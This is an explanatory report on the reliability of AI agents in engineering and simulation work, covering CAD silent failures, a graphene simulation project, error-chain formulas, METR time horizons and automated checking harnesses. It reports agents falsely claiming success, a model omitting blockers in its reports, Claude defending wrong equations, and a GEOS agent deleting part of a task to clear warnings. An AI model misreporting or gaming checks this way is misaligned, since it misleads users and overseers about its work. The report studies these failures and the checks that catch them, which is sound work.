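Without the bracket, the silent-failure rate is 11.1 percent for single-shot agents, 1.4 percent with the claim rule and zero for the three-role team. Measuring first still helps, but the original rates partly reflect an unclear specification. The agents had no one to ask during the automated test, so they had to choose an interpretation themselves.

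The lifting bracket in the earlier example could have the same problem. If the specification said only "150 mm arm", the agent might measure from the column face or from the front of the back plate. With a back plate 15 mm thick, measuring from the plate puts the hoist 165 mm from the column and raises the bending moment from 735 to about 809 N·m. Neither the solver nor a geometry check would show which distance the client meant.

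The checks also missed errors at first. Midway through the study, Rodrigues and colleagues tightened them, for example by measuring how deep each hole went, and regraded 519 attempts. Eighteen verdicts changed from pass to fail, and none changed from fail to pass. The original checks had missed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that set, more than a third. However, the engineer judged that three of the 18 silent failures outside the L-bracket task were acceptable parts.

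### Would newer models make fewer silent errors?

Models newer than these four already existed when the study came out. Rodrigues and colleagues ran most attempts in June 2026, and Starostina and colleagues have since used stronger models for design work, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

Capability mattered in the study. When single-shot agents claimed that a valid part was finished, the part was wrong 37 percent of the time for DeepSeek and 31 percent for Haiku, compared with 10 percent for Sonnet and 8 percent for Qwen. Newer models would probably do better on these parts, which are standard shapes that appear often in training data. Unusual shapes, which the study did not include, could be harder for any model.

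Misleading reports remain a concern with the latest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". OpenAI reported in its launch announcement that, in two tests, the GPT-6.2 models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Added instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

### A graphene simulation in six stages

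The CAD study had an exact answer for each part. In a simulation of coupled physical processes, the answer may be unknown beforehand, and a wrong equation can produce a convincing picture. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) documents how this happened in one project.

The lead researcher had a background in electrical engineering and some programming experience but had taken no courses in fluid mechanics or heat transfer. The task was to simulate the growth of graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, on copper foil. Methane, hydrogen and argon flow at low pressure through a tube furnace at 1,273 K (1,000 °C), and carbon from the methane settles on the copper. The researcher used MOOSE, an open-source simulation program, with two AI assistants, Codex (running GPT-5.4 and later GPT-5.5) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6).

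When the researcher asked for the complete simulation in a single prompt, neither assistant ever produced one that converged. The researcher then built the model in six stages, each with a criterion fixed before work on it began. Even if the solution converged, the researcher had to check independently that it met the criterion before going on.

| Stage | What the model adds | Criterion for going on |
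|---|---|---|
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends of the tube and 1,273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane | No methane disappears while the surface reaction is absent |
| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centre of the tube is twice the inlet speed, within 1 percent |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up in the heated zone as its density falls |
| 5 | Methane in the expanding gas | Mass balances within 1 percent, and no methane disappears without a reaction |
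| 6 | Graphene growth | Coverage stays between 0 and 1, methane flows balance within 0.3 percent, and switching off the reaction restores the stage 5 result |

The researcher went through the stages with each assistant twice, once with only the geometry and process data and once with four instructions drawn from published research. One instruction specified the equation for methane transport. With the instructions, the last stage took GPT two prompts instead of 23 and Claude four instead of 11. Part of this reduction came from work a person had already done, since the instructions gave the assistants some of the correct physics.

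### False summits

Chiang and He call a simulation a false summit if it converges and looks plausible but contains the wrong physics. One example came from the equation that describes how the gas carries methane along. The correct form is

∂(ρY)/∂t + ∇·(ρ**u**Y) = ∇·(ρD∇Y),

where ρ is the density of the gas, **u** its velocity, Y the mass fraction of methane and D its diffusivity. The symbol ∇· measures how much more of something flows out of a small region than flows in.

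Without the published instructions, both assistants used ∇·(**u**Y), which leaves out the density, ρ. This is harmless when density is constant, but the gas in the furnace expands about fourfold as it heats, so more volume leaves each region than enters it. In steady flow, the mass entering and leaving still balances, so ∇·(ρ**u**) is zero and evenly mixed methane stays evenly mixed. Without ρ, the extra volume counts as methane leaving the region, and methane disappears although nothing has consumed it.

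In one version of the model, the methane level dipped slightly around the copper foil, where graphene growth would use it up. In another, which suppressed the faulty term, it fell to about 27 percent of the inlet value. Both results could be mistaken for the effect of a chemical reaction. The researcher could expose the error by switching the reaction off, because the methane level should then be the same throughout the tube. With the correct equation, it varied by less than 0.01 percent.

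### Good arguments for wrong results

A later false summit was harder to find because the assistant kept defending it. Claude, working with the published instructions, wrote three successive versions of the graphene growth model, and each had different faults:

- The first version left out a factor that slows growth as the copper fills up, and also left out the hydrogen that removes carbon from the surface.
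- The second had an ineffective connection between the reaction and the gas, a fixed methane value where the model should have read the local one, and a mismatch of units.
- The third used an upside-down formula for gas density, which made the graphene grow far too fast.

Claude justified all three with the same argument about the Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the gas brings in new material. When this number is small, fresh methane arrives faster than the surface uses it, so the methane level in the gas stays nearly uniform. That reasoning is sound, but the level is also nearly uniform in the corrected model, so it could not show whether the reaction in the model was right.

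GPT used the same argument in both of its series. Errors in the density formula had reduced the reaction almost to zero, and in one series an error in the molar mass of carbon also contributed.

In the third version of Claude's simulation, graphene covered 98.5 percent of the surface after half a second. The simulation had converged, the coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and the mass balance was almost perfect. When the researcher questioned how quickly the graphene had spread, Claude argued its case in more detail. Asked again, it reached the same conclusion in different terms. The researcher found the faults only by checking the equations and code by hand.

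A short calculation would have raised the alarm. The time to cover the surface is roughly the amount of carbon in a full layer divided by the rate at which carbon arrives:

τ ≈ Γ / J.

A τ of half a second is far too short. Chiang and He give 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ mol/m² for the full layer, and dividing that by the rate they list for the GPT models, 7.1 × 10⁻⁸ mol/m² per second, gives almost 900 seconds. Their own estimate of the error, a factor of about 200, implies around 100 seconds. The criterion for stage 6 did not include τ, so the stage gate could not catch the mistake. Chiang and He now recommend adding it.

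### Silent drift

The study also describes silent drift, in which a wrong value enters early and passes unnoticed from stage to stage. In stage 3, GPT set the inlet gas speed to 14.6 m/s instead of 3.45 m/s. The error went unnoticed for 13 more prompts, until the researcher found it in stage 6.

The correct gas speed can be calculated from the flow rate. The supply delivers 100.5 cm³ of gas per minute, measured at standard temperature and pressure. At the furnace's low pressure and an inlet temperature of 300 K, the gas expands to about 1,040 times that volume, giving a flow of roughly 1,750 cm³ per second. The tube has a cross-section of 5.07 cm², so the gas moves at 3.45 m/s. Using the furnace temperature of 1,273 K instead gives 14.6 m/s, which may be how the error arose.

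The value passed the stage 3 criterion because the criterion compared the speed at the centre of the tube with the speed at the inlet. If the inlet speed is four times too high, the centre speed is too, and the ratio is unchanged. The criterion also used a ratio of two, which is correct for a round tube, but Chiang and He describe their model as a flat two-dimensional channel, for which the standard theory gives 1.5. An engineer who sets a criterion in advance also has to check that it fits the model.

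Other early mistakes stayed hidden because they had no effect at first. For example, GPT left out the copper foil, and this was only noticeable in stage 4, when the expected flow pattern around the foil did not appear.

### What one newcomer's project can show

The graphene study follows one researcher on one problem, so it cannot show how often such errors occur. The same person worked with both assistants, so experience from one series could have helped in the next. That person also classified the failures, and another observer might have sorted some of them differently. GPT also changed version partway through one series.

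Chiang and He observed that GPT tended to carry wrong numbers forward, while Claude tended to defend incomplete equations. This comparison is a poor basis for choosing a model because it comes from a single project with one user and 71 prompts in total.

The faults are better documented, since the study gives the wrong equations and values next to the corrected ones. It shows that a simulation can pass several sensible tests and still be wrong. The final model has not been fully validated either, because its reaction rates are estimates that nobody has calibrated against growth measured in this reactor.

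### Why these errors are hard to see

A wrong result can look just like a right one. The flawed graphene simulations produced smooth, coloured maps of methane levels, and the CAD agents delivered solids that rendered properly. *Reliability by Architecture*, a 2026 study of agents that simulate several physical processes at once, notes that an agent can produce such a result by combining parts of an input file that are each valid but do not fit together physically. In the stent study's set-up test, the weaker models reported success on simulations that measured the wrong thing.

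A wrong number may also look reasonable. In a staged test of Paimon's lithium calculation, 17.8 percent of the runs that reached the last step gave a wrong answer within a factor of two of the right one. An engineer without a reference value would have little reason to question such an answer. Adding a group of reviewing models lowered the share of these answers to 7.5 percent.

Later production steps catch some of these errors. An inspector who measures the first part will notice a wrong outer dimension, and an assembler will notice that a bolt does not go through. But if the workshop manufactures directly from the CAD model, the inspector may check the part against that same model, and a part that matches a wrong model will pass. Rodrigues and colleagues also found that silent failures were concentrated in internal features, which are easy to miss by eye.

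An agent can make a wrong result harder to catch by claiming that it succeeded. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied agents in simulated customer service and found that in some settings 45 to 48 percent of failures came with a false claim of success. In a setting where the user could also act on the system, the figure was 3 percent. Language models that judged the conversations were poor at spotting the false claims, partly because they relied on confident closing phrases. Rodrigues and colleagues did not test whether engineers are better at spotting them.

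People also make mistakes when they write tasks and reference solutions. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026), a benchmark on simulating mechanisms, reports that the best commercial model found about as many human errors in the tasks and reference solutions as it made itself on the easier levels. When an agent's result disagrees with the reference, the agent may therefore be right, and someone has to work out which of the two is wrong.

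Recognizing a wrong result takes knowledge of the subject, which is often what the user hoped to get from the agent. Chiang and He describe a threshold of knowledge below which users mistake a false summit for success. In the bracket job, an engineer could use the simple beam calculation to catch a stress value that was ten times too low. A user who cannot do that calculation has only the agent's explanation, and the graphene project shows that an agent can give a detailed, physically sensible explanation for a wrong result.

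## How do errors build up over a long chain of steps?

An agent has many chances to enter a wrong value during a long job, and a single wrong value can spoil the result, as the inlet gas speed did in the graphene project. A simple formula shows how quickly the risk grows with the number of steps. Real agents don't fully meet the formula's assumptions, but the ways they depart from them help show where checks are useful.

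### The chain formula

Suppose an agent does a job in n steps and gets each step right with probability p. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so an error in one doesn't change the odds in the next, that nobody repairs anything, and that the result is right only if every step is. Two steps are then both right with probability p × p, and the whole chain is right with probability

P = pⁿ.

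| Chance that each step is right | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 96% | 90% |

An agent that makes one error in 100 steps gets about a third of its 40-step jobs wrong. To get 95 percent of those jobs right, it would need a per-step success rate of p = 0.95^(1/40), or about 0.9987, which is about one error in 780 steps.

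The formula works only if p and n refer to the same kind of step. Forty tool calls that are each right 99 percent of the time can be grouped into eight stages of five calls, with each stage right about 95 percent of the time. Someone who measured 95 percent per stage but applied that rate to each of the 40 calls would predict a success rate of 13 percent instead of 67 percent.

### What checks add

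Now suppose that checks find and correctly repair a share c of the errors. An error then enters at a given step and survives with probability (1 − p)(1 − c), so

P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − c)]ⁿ.

If each step has a probability p = 0.99 of being correct, and checks catch and fix a share c = 0.8 of the errors, the surviving errors fall from one in 100 steps to one in 500. Over 40 steps, the chance of a correct result rises from 67 to about 92 percent. With p = 0.95, the same checks raise it from 13 to only 67 percent. An error counts toward c only if the repair is correct, so a reviewer who replaces one wrong load with another does not increase c.

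The formula doesn't include the timing of the checks. Checking after every step and checking once at the end both give 92 percent if each approach repairs 80 percent of the errors. They differ in rework, because the agent has to redo everything that depends on the wrong value. If an error is equally likely at any of the 40 steps, finding it immediately means redoing one step. With a check after every tenth step, the agent redoes five or six steps on average, and with a single check at the end, about 20. If ten of those 20 are two-hour simulations like the ones in the stent study, rerunning them takes 20 hours of computing. Frequent checks also take time, so the best spacing depends on how long each check takes.

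A late check may also find fewer errors. At step 2 of the bracket job, a checker can compare the chosen steel with the requirements in a few seconds. By step 7, the agent has used that steel's stress limit to choose the arm's thickness, and the report and drawing agree, so the checker has to go back to the original requirement to see the mistake. If a late check repairs 50 percent of errors instead of 80 percent, the chance of a correct result drops from 92 to 82 percent.

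Some errors, however, show up only late in the chain. Two parts may each meet their own specification and still not fit together. A load test on a prototype can also reveal a weakness introduced at any earlier step.

### Where real agents depart from the formula

Agents repair some of their own errors, mostly those that cause a visible failure. Foam-Agent, for example, used error messages to correct its input files. Suppose an agent makes an error in 5 percent of its steps, and four fifths of these errors are visible and get repaired. The undetected errors in the remaining 1 percent of steps spoil about a third of 40-step jobs, and the agent delivers all of those jobs as finished.

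Errors also share causes, so they are not independent. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded all six times on only one task in 64. The outcome therefore depended heavily on the task.

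The formula can be too pessimistic when errors share a cause. Suppose an agent makes no errors in 90 percent of its jobs, but gets only 90 percent of steps right in the other 10 percent, which involve an unfamiliar material. On average, it gets 99 percent of steps right. About 90 percent of its 40-step jobs contain no errors, compared with 67 percent if the same errors were spread evenly. The jobs with the unfamiliar material contain four errors each on average. A firm using this agent would gain more from recognising those jobs than from spreading its checks evenly over all of them.

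The same clustering makes some checks weaker than they look. If an agent misreads the 150 mm arm in step 1, it can build the geometry, run the solver and produce the drawing without another mistake, all for the wrong bracket. Checks that only compare each step with the previous step will pass. A test that the agent writes may contain the same misreading, and a second run may repeat it.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

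Because results vary between runs, researchers use two different measures for repeated attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. If each run succeeds independently with probability q, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ and pass^k = qᵏ.

The agent that gets 67 percent of its 40-step jobs right has a 99.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts (pass@5) and a 13 percent chance of succeeding all five times (pass^5). The 13 percent comes from the chain formula, because five 40-step jobs make a chain of 200 steps.

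Researchers average these values over a set of tasks, and the result depends on how the successes are distributed among them. The table compares two agents that both succeed in half of all runs. The second follows the pattern METR found for GPT-5, with the mixed tasks set at 50 percent for illustration.

| Agent | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 97% | 3% |
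| Always succeeds on a third of tasks, never on a third, half the time on a third | 66% | 34% |

Running the second agent again helps only with the mixed tasks.

Pass@k is the relevant measure when something can reliably pick out a good run. In the stent study, fixed code scored every design, so one good design among 15 simulations was enough. Without such a scorer, five runs of the bracket job produce five drawings, with no way to tell which is right. Pass^k matters when an agent repeats a job, such as a weekly load calculation, and people use every result.

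### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeated success is only one part of reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) draws on aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical fields to define four dimensions of reliability, which it measures with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What it covers | How the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same outcome, use similar actions and cost about the same | Five runs of each task |
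| Robustness | Whether performance holds up when conditions change | Reworded instructions, tool faults and changed data formats |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | The agent rated its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are | A language model graded the agent's actions |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding information on the web and working with files. In τ-bench, the agent handles simulated customer requests, such as changing a flight booking. They used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24.

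The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. It improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, although the models became much more accurate. The gains were moderate on τ-bench and very small on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues left safety out of the average because a good average could hide a rare but catastrophic action.

The individual results were more mixed. Newer models broke fewer rules, and their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. On τ-bench, but not on GAIA, their confidence also became better at separating successes from failures. Most models coped well with tool faults, but many did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. An engineering firm's test of an agent on one wording of a specification may therefore not predict how the agent will perform on another.

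Outcomes still varied between runs of the same task, even for the newest models. The researchers measured this with

C = average of (2p̂ − 1)²,

where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds on a task. An agent that succeeds five times out of five scores 1, and so does one that fails five times out of five. Four successes give 0.36 and three give 0.04.

This formula may explain part of the gap between accuracy and reliability. If a model goes from failing a task every time to succeeding in three of five runs, it has become more useful, but its consistency score on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. The researchers wanted to measure reliability separately from capability, so a low score means that an agent is unpredictable, not necessarily that it is worse. The consistency score also rewards taking the same actions in the same order, which matters for an audit but matters less when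 there are several correct ways to produce a bracket.

Neither benchmark includes physical engineering tasks, and the researchers tested only one harness on each. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the results don't show whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 is more consistent.

### How long a task can agents complete?

METR has measured how newer models' success changes with the length of a task. It estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, usually by paying skilled people to do it, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50 percent, and the 80 percent horizon is defined the same way. Both describe how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long it can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster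 than people on tasks they complete.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Its 80 percent horizon was only 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. By March 2026, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because the model could already do most of METR's tasks.

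In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements to include much longer tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*), and the length of task that leading models can handle doubles about every 3.6 months.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under different assumptions. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of how long tasks take humans were systematically wrong. Most of the human times in the November update are estimates.

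### Clean tasks and real work

METR's main tasks are self-contained problems from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and results that software can score. The people whose times serve as the human baseline had little background on each task, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers rather than staff who know the project.

Agents do worse on work that software cannot score. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while every model was clearly below it a year earlier.

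Agents' success rates vary greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports figures from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Without human help, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs, but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs a finished model. A single value of p for all three kinds of work would be misleading.

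*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared such company data with estimates based on METR's chart. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. Faisal gives the real-work horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The exact ratios are uncertain because Naam derived the longer horizons from other benchmark scores, not from direct METR measurements of these models. Shorter horizons on real work are consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks.

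The newest models also fell short when the research organisation Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Why an 80 percent horizon is not a release level

At the 80 percent horizon, an agent gets about one task in five wrong. If a project needs five tasks of that difficulty and their errors are independent, all five will be right only about 33 percent of the time. The horizon doesn't measure whether the agent reports its failures or how much harm they would do.

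METR does not publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR's curve is logistic in the logarithm of human time, so the two figures for GPT-5 determine its shape. Extending that curve gives a rough estimate of about 30 seconds for GPT-5's 99 percent horizon. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours and a curve of the same shape would have a 99 percent horizon of less than ten minutes.

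These numbers are only illustrations, because the curve may not keep its shape. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly changes between tasks that take humans two minutes and those that take 30. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Extending an AI's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

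Even 99 percent would be low for some engineering work. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. That target applies to a system in operation, not a design task, and manufacturers don't reach it by relying on one designer to be right every time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds 90 percent of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work, but unacceptable when its output takes effect without review.

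## Which checks can be left to software or to a second agent?

Software can check anything an engineer can state as a fixed rule, such as whether the load in the solver's input file matches the load in the requirements. A second AI agent can also look for errors that no rule covers, but it often misses the same errors as the first agent and may reject good work.

### What the model does and what fixed code does

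Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi's *Reliability by Architecture*, a November 2026 study, tests the limits of automatic checks in simulations of carbon dioxide (CO₂) storage, where operators inject the gas into porous rock beneath a sealing layer. The simulator, an open-source program named GEOS, computes how the gas and the salt water in the rock move and how the rock deforms.

GEOS reads its setup from a structured text file that can contain about 275 element types with nearly 3,000 attributes. The format changes between releases, so a language model may write a file that looks right but uses obsolete syntax.

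The language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, does only part of the work. It extracts values such as the injection rate from the user's request, writes the parts of the input file for which no construction rule exists, and suggests repairs when a run fails. Fixed code converts units, assigns materials to regions of the mesh and calculates any values that follow from others. For example, the pressure of the salt water rises with depth at a rate that depends on its density, so the code calculates the starting pressure from the simulator's fluid model rather than leaving the language model to estimate it. Fixed code also selects the next stage of the workflow and accepts or rejects the result.

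### Five checks in order

| Check | What the code compares | An error it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Input structure | The input file with GEOS's list of permitted elements and attributes | A required element is missing |
| 2. Physical admissibility | Values and their combinations with physical and numerical limits | The rock has a negative density |
| 3. Agreement of input with request | The set-up with the user's description | The injection rate is 5 kg/s instead of 2 kg/s |
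| 4. Physics of the result | The computed fields with physical laws | The stored CO₂ does not match the injected mass |
| 5. Agreement of output with request | The saved results with the requested outcome or a reference simulation | The simulation ends too early |

The first three checks come before the simulation and the last two after it. The harness accepts a result only if the run finishes and every applicable check passes. If the data for a check are missing, the harness does not accept the result.

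The third and fifth checks are necessary because a simulation can obey physical laws and still model the wrong scenario. During development, one request specified injection at 2 kg/s for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The agent's input files set the rate to 5 or 10 kg/s and never stopped the injection. These runs passed the mass-balance check because the amount of gas stored matched the amount injected. The researchers then used fixed code to build the injection schedule and compare it with the request, and five new runs passed every check.

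Another test shows that checking only the results is not enough. The researchers planted seven errors in a valid input file, one at a time, and skipped the input checks. Five of the errors stopped the run or failed the physics check, but two passed. One was a negative rock density, which the physics check missed because it reads only the density of the fluid. In the other, the sealing layer had the permeability of the storage rock, so it no longer formed a seal. That value is physically possible, and over the simulated period it did not change any checked output enough to fail the check.

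The code can catch the faulty seal only if it compares each layer's permeability with the value requested for that layer. One of the study's input checks is much looser and passes if any permeability in the file is within a factor of 12 of the requested value. An engineer who reads "permeability check passed" therefore needs to know what the check compares.

Some differences can be found only by comparing a run with a reference simulation. When the researchers made the initial time step 1,000 times longer and switched off a numerical safeguard, the run still passed the physics checks, but its results differed from the original simulation by up to 8.6 percent. The limit for reproducing the original was 1 percent. A new problem may have no reference simulation to compare with.

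### Eighty attempts on two problems

Taverniers and colleagues ran 80 attempts on two flow problems to find out which parts of the system mattered. One problem followed a cloud of CO₂ rising through the rock, and the other had one well injecting and another extracting. Each row of the table covers 20 attempts and adds a component to the system in the row above.

| What the agent had | Structurally valid files | Accepted results |
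|---|---|---|
| The request alone | 5 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Plus documentation, examples and construction instructions | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Plus fixed code that corrects the file's structure | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Plus fixed code that calculates starting conditions and well controls | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

With documentation and examples, the model wrote files that GEOS could read, but the values in them were still wrong. In the third row, all ten attempts at the first problem had the wrong starting pressure or temperature. In nine of the ten two-well attempts, the well pressures did not have the requested relation to the rock pressure, and the tenth stopped at a pressure limit before the simulation.

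Correcting the structure is necessary once the values are right, although the third row might suggest it is useless. The researchers used fixed code to calculate the values in 20 saved files. Nine of the files led to accepted results without the structural corrections, and all 20 did with them.

The final 20 out of 20 came from the same two problems the researchers had used while developing the rules. A different problem may need new construction rules and checks, which someone has to write and test. The study used one model for all 80 attempts, and newer models might get more of the starting conditions right by themselves.

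### Repairs that keep the task intact

An agent can also make an error message disappear by removing part of the task. During development, the GEOS agent rewrote a whole input file to get rid of warnings about its events, which tell the simulator what to do and when. The new file left out the event that drove the solver, so GEOS exited without calculating a single time step.

The researchers therefore restricted repairs to local changes. For an input file supplied by the user, a repair now works as follows:

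1. If a prescribed correction fits the error, fixed code applies it.
2. Otherwise, the model reads the request, the file and the error messages, and proposes a change to one named attribute or element.
3. Fixed code makes the change in a copy and checks that the copy is valid and still contains the required content. If not, it discards the copy.
4. GEOS runs the corrected file, and the result goes through the usual checks.

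The harness won't repeat an edit that failed to fix the same error. It allows at most 20 correction attempts, or 18 for severe errors, and then passes an unresolved input or runtime failure to a person. After a failed check on the results, it allows only two attempts. The rules are looser for files that the model generated itself. The model may rewrite these files, but the code rejects versions that drop required parts such as the solver or all the wells.

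In a test with three planted defects, the agent fixed each one with a single local edit and left the valid files unchanged. The researchers chose defects that the system was designed to repair, so the test does not show how often it would fix an unexpected one.

In *CAX-Agent*, Lin, Hai and colleagues (2026) measured how much different kinds of repair help their agent, which writes scripts for MAPDL, a finite-element program. The agent attempted 50 simple structural and thermal tasks three times each with each kind of repair, for 450 runs in total.

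| Response to a failed run | Script runs allowed | Completed | Average quality (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 69% | 2.74 |
| Four fixed correction rules | 2 | 77% | 3.17 |
| Model reads the error log and rewrites the script | 4 | 93% | 3.59 |

The harness controlled the number of attempts in every case. The model's advantage may come partly from having more attempts, but the model could also respond to errors that the four rules did not cover. A run counted as complete if it produced at least one image of the results, so 93 percent is not the share of correct simulations. Human raters judged quality from the images, where a wrong load can be hard to see.

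### The log of assumptions

A request rarely specifies every value that a simulation needs. When the GEOS harness fills a gap with a predefined default, it logs the component, field, value and reason. An engineer can read this log, but the harness does not wait for approval before using the default.

The log leaves out any values that the language model chose. The finished input file doesn't show whether a number came from the request or from the model, so the code can't tell which ones to record. A short log may therefore mean that the request was complete, or that the model filled in missing values and the log didn't record them.

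The simulator's own defaults can also be missing from a log. In *Agentic Scientific Simulation* (Lie, Møyner and colleagues, 2026), an agent called JutulGPT built a model of water pushing oil through underground rock and then wrote a technical report on it. A second agent rebuilt the model from the report alone. Both simulations ran without errors, but the fluids behaved very differently.

The difference came from compressibility, which is how much a fluid shrinks under pressure. The first agent had called a function that made the fluids compressible by default. It didn't treat this as a choice, so it didn't record it in its log or report. The second agent found no information on compressibility and set it to zero. Lie and colleagues suggest giving the agent a checklist of every setting the simulator fills in by default, and requiring it to log each one or ask the user. For the bracket, the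 checklist could include how the solver treats the contact between the back plate and the column.

### Escalation to an expert

The GEOS harness also stops for a person when it detects a request it cannot fulfil. The tested version of GEOS crashes if it has to create a fault in the rock during the run and also model a well inside the mesh. An engineer can avoid the crash by building the fault into the mesh beforehand or by replacing the well with a simple source of CO₂.

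In one test, the request ruled out both alternatives. The harness detected the conflict before generating an input file, sent the request for human review, and saved its state so that work could continue after the decision. An agent that replaced the well without telling the user would have produced a working simulation of something the user had explicitly refused. The test covered one conflict that the researchers knew about beforehand, so it is weak evidence of how the harness would handle an unfamiliar one.

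### A second model as the checker

Taverniers and colleagues also tested a language model as an additional checker on 12 pairs of input files. In each pair, one file was valid and the other contradicted an explicit requirement that the fixed checks did not cover. The model found all 12 contradictions, but it approved only one of the 12 valid files and sent the other 11 to a person. The researchers had decided in advance to require at least 11 approvals, so they left the model out of their main results. The checking agent in the CAD study also held back correct parts, and more of them than wrong ones.

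Other AI checkers are too lenient, especially with their own work. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six small models questions about medical images, then had each model judge its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71 percent of their wrong answers. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself.

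Hiding the earlier wrong answer from the models did not solve the problem, because they made the same or a compatible error 79 percent of the time when they answered again. A better method was to find a small visible detail that would settle the matter and have the model report only that detail. This caught 24 percent of the wrongly accepted answers, but it also overturned 12 percent of the correct ones. These were small models working on images, so the figures may not apply to the strongest models or to engineering files. The method does suggest a better way to use a second agent on the bracket. An engineer could ask it which faces the simulation holds fixed and compare the answer with the requirements, rather than ask whether the simulation is right.

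Agents can miss errors when they test their own engineering code. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, gave agents 17 finite-element programming tasks and examined 249 attempts in which the submitted code was wrong. In 73 percent of these, the agent's tests covered too little. In 70 percent, the agent relied on general consistency checks, and in 28.5 percent, the tests contained the same error as the code.

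With separate agents for coding and testing, the chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed was 88.8 percent, compared with 77.1 percent for Claude Opus 5 working as a single agent. The researchers call this part of the study exploratory.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

A checker helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. In the earlier 40-step example, checks that repaired 80 percent of the errors gave a 92 percent chance of a correct result. If the checker shares the misunderstanding behind half of the agent's errors, it repairs only 40 percent of all errors, and the chance falls to 79 percent.

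Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this overlap by asking nine models from seven developers how pairs of sentences relate to each other, for example whether one contradicts the other. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is approximately

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. If the errors are unrelated, φ is 0 and nine models count as nine votes. If the models always make the same errors, φ is 1 and they count as one. Kohli found a correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such models would be worth less than 2.6.

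When all nine models agreed, they were still wrong about 9 percent of the time. Answers were counted as correct if they matched the majority view of 100 people, who often disagreed with each other, so some of these errors may be defensible. The models' errors could overlap less on engineering questions with a measurable answer.

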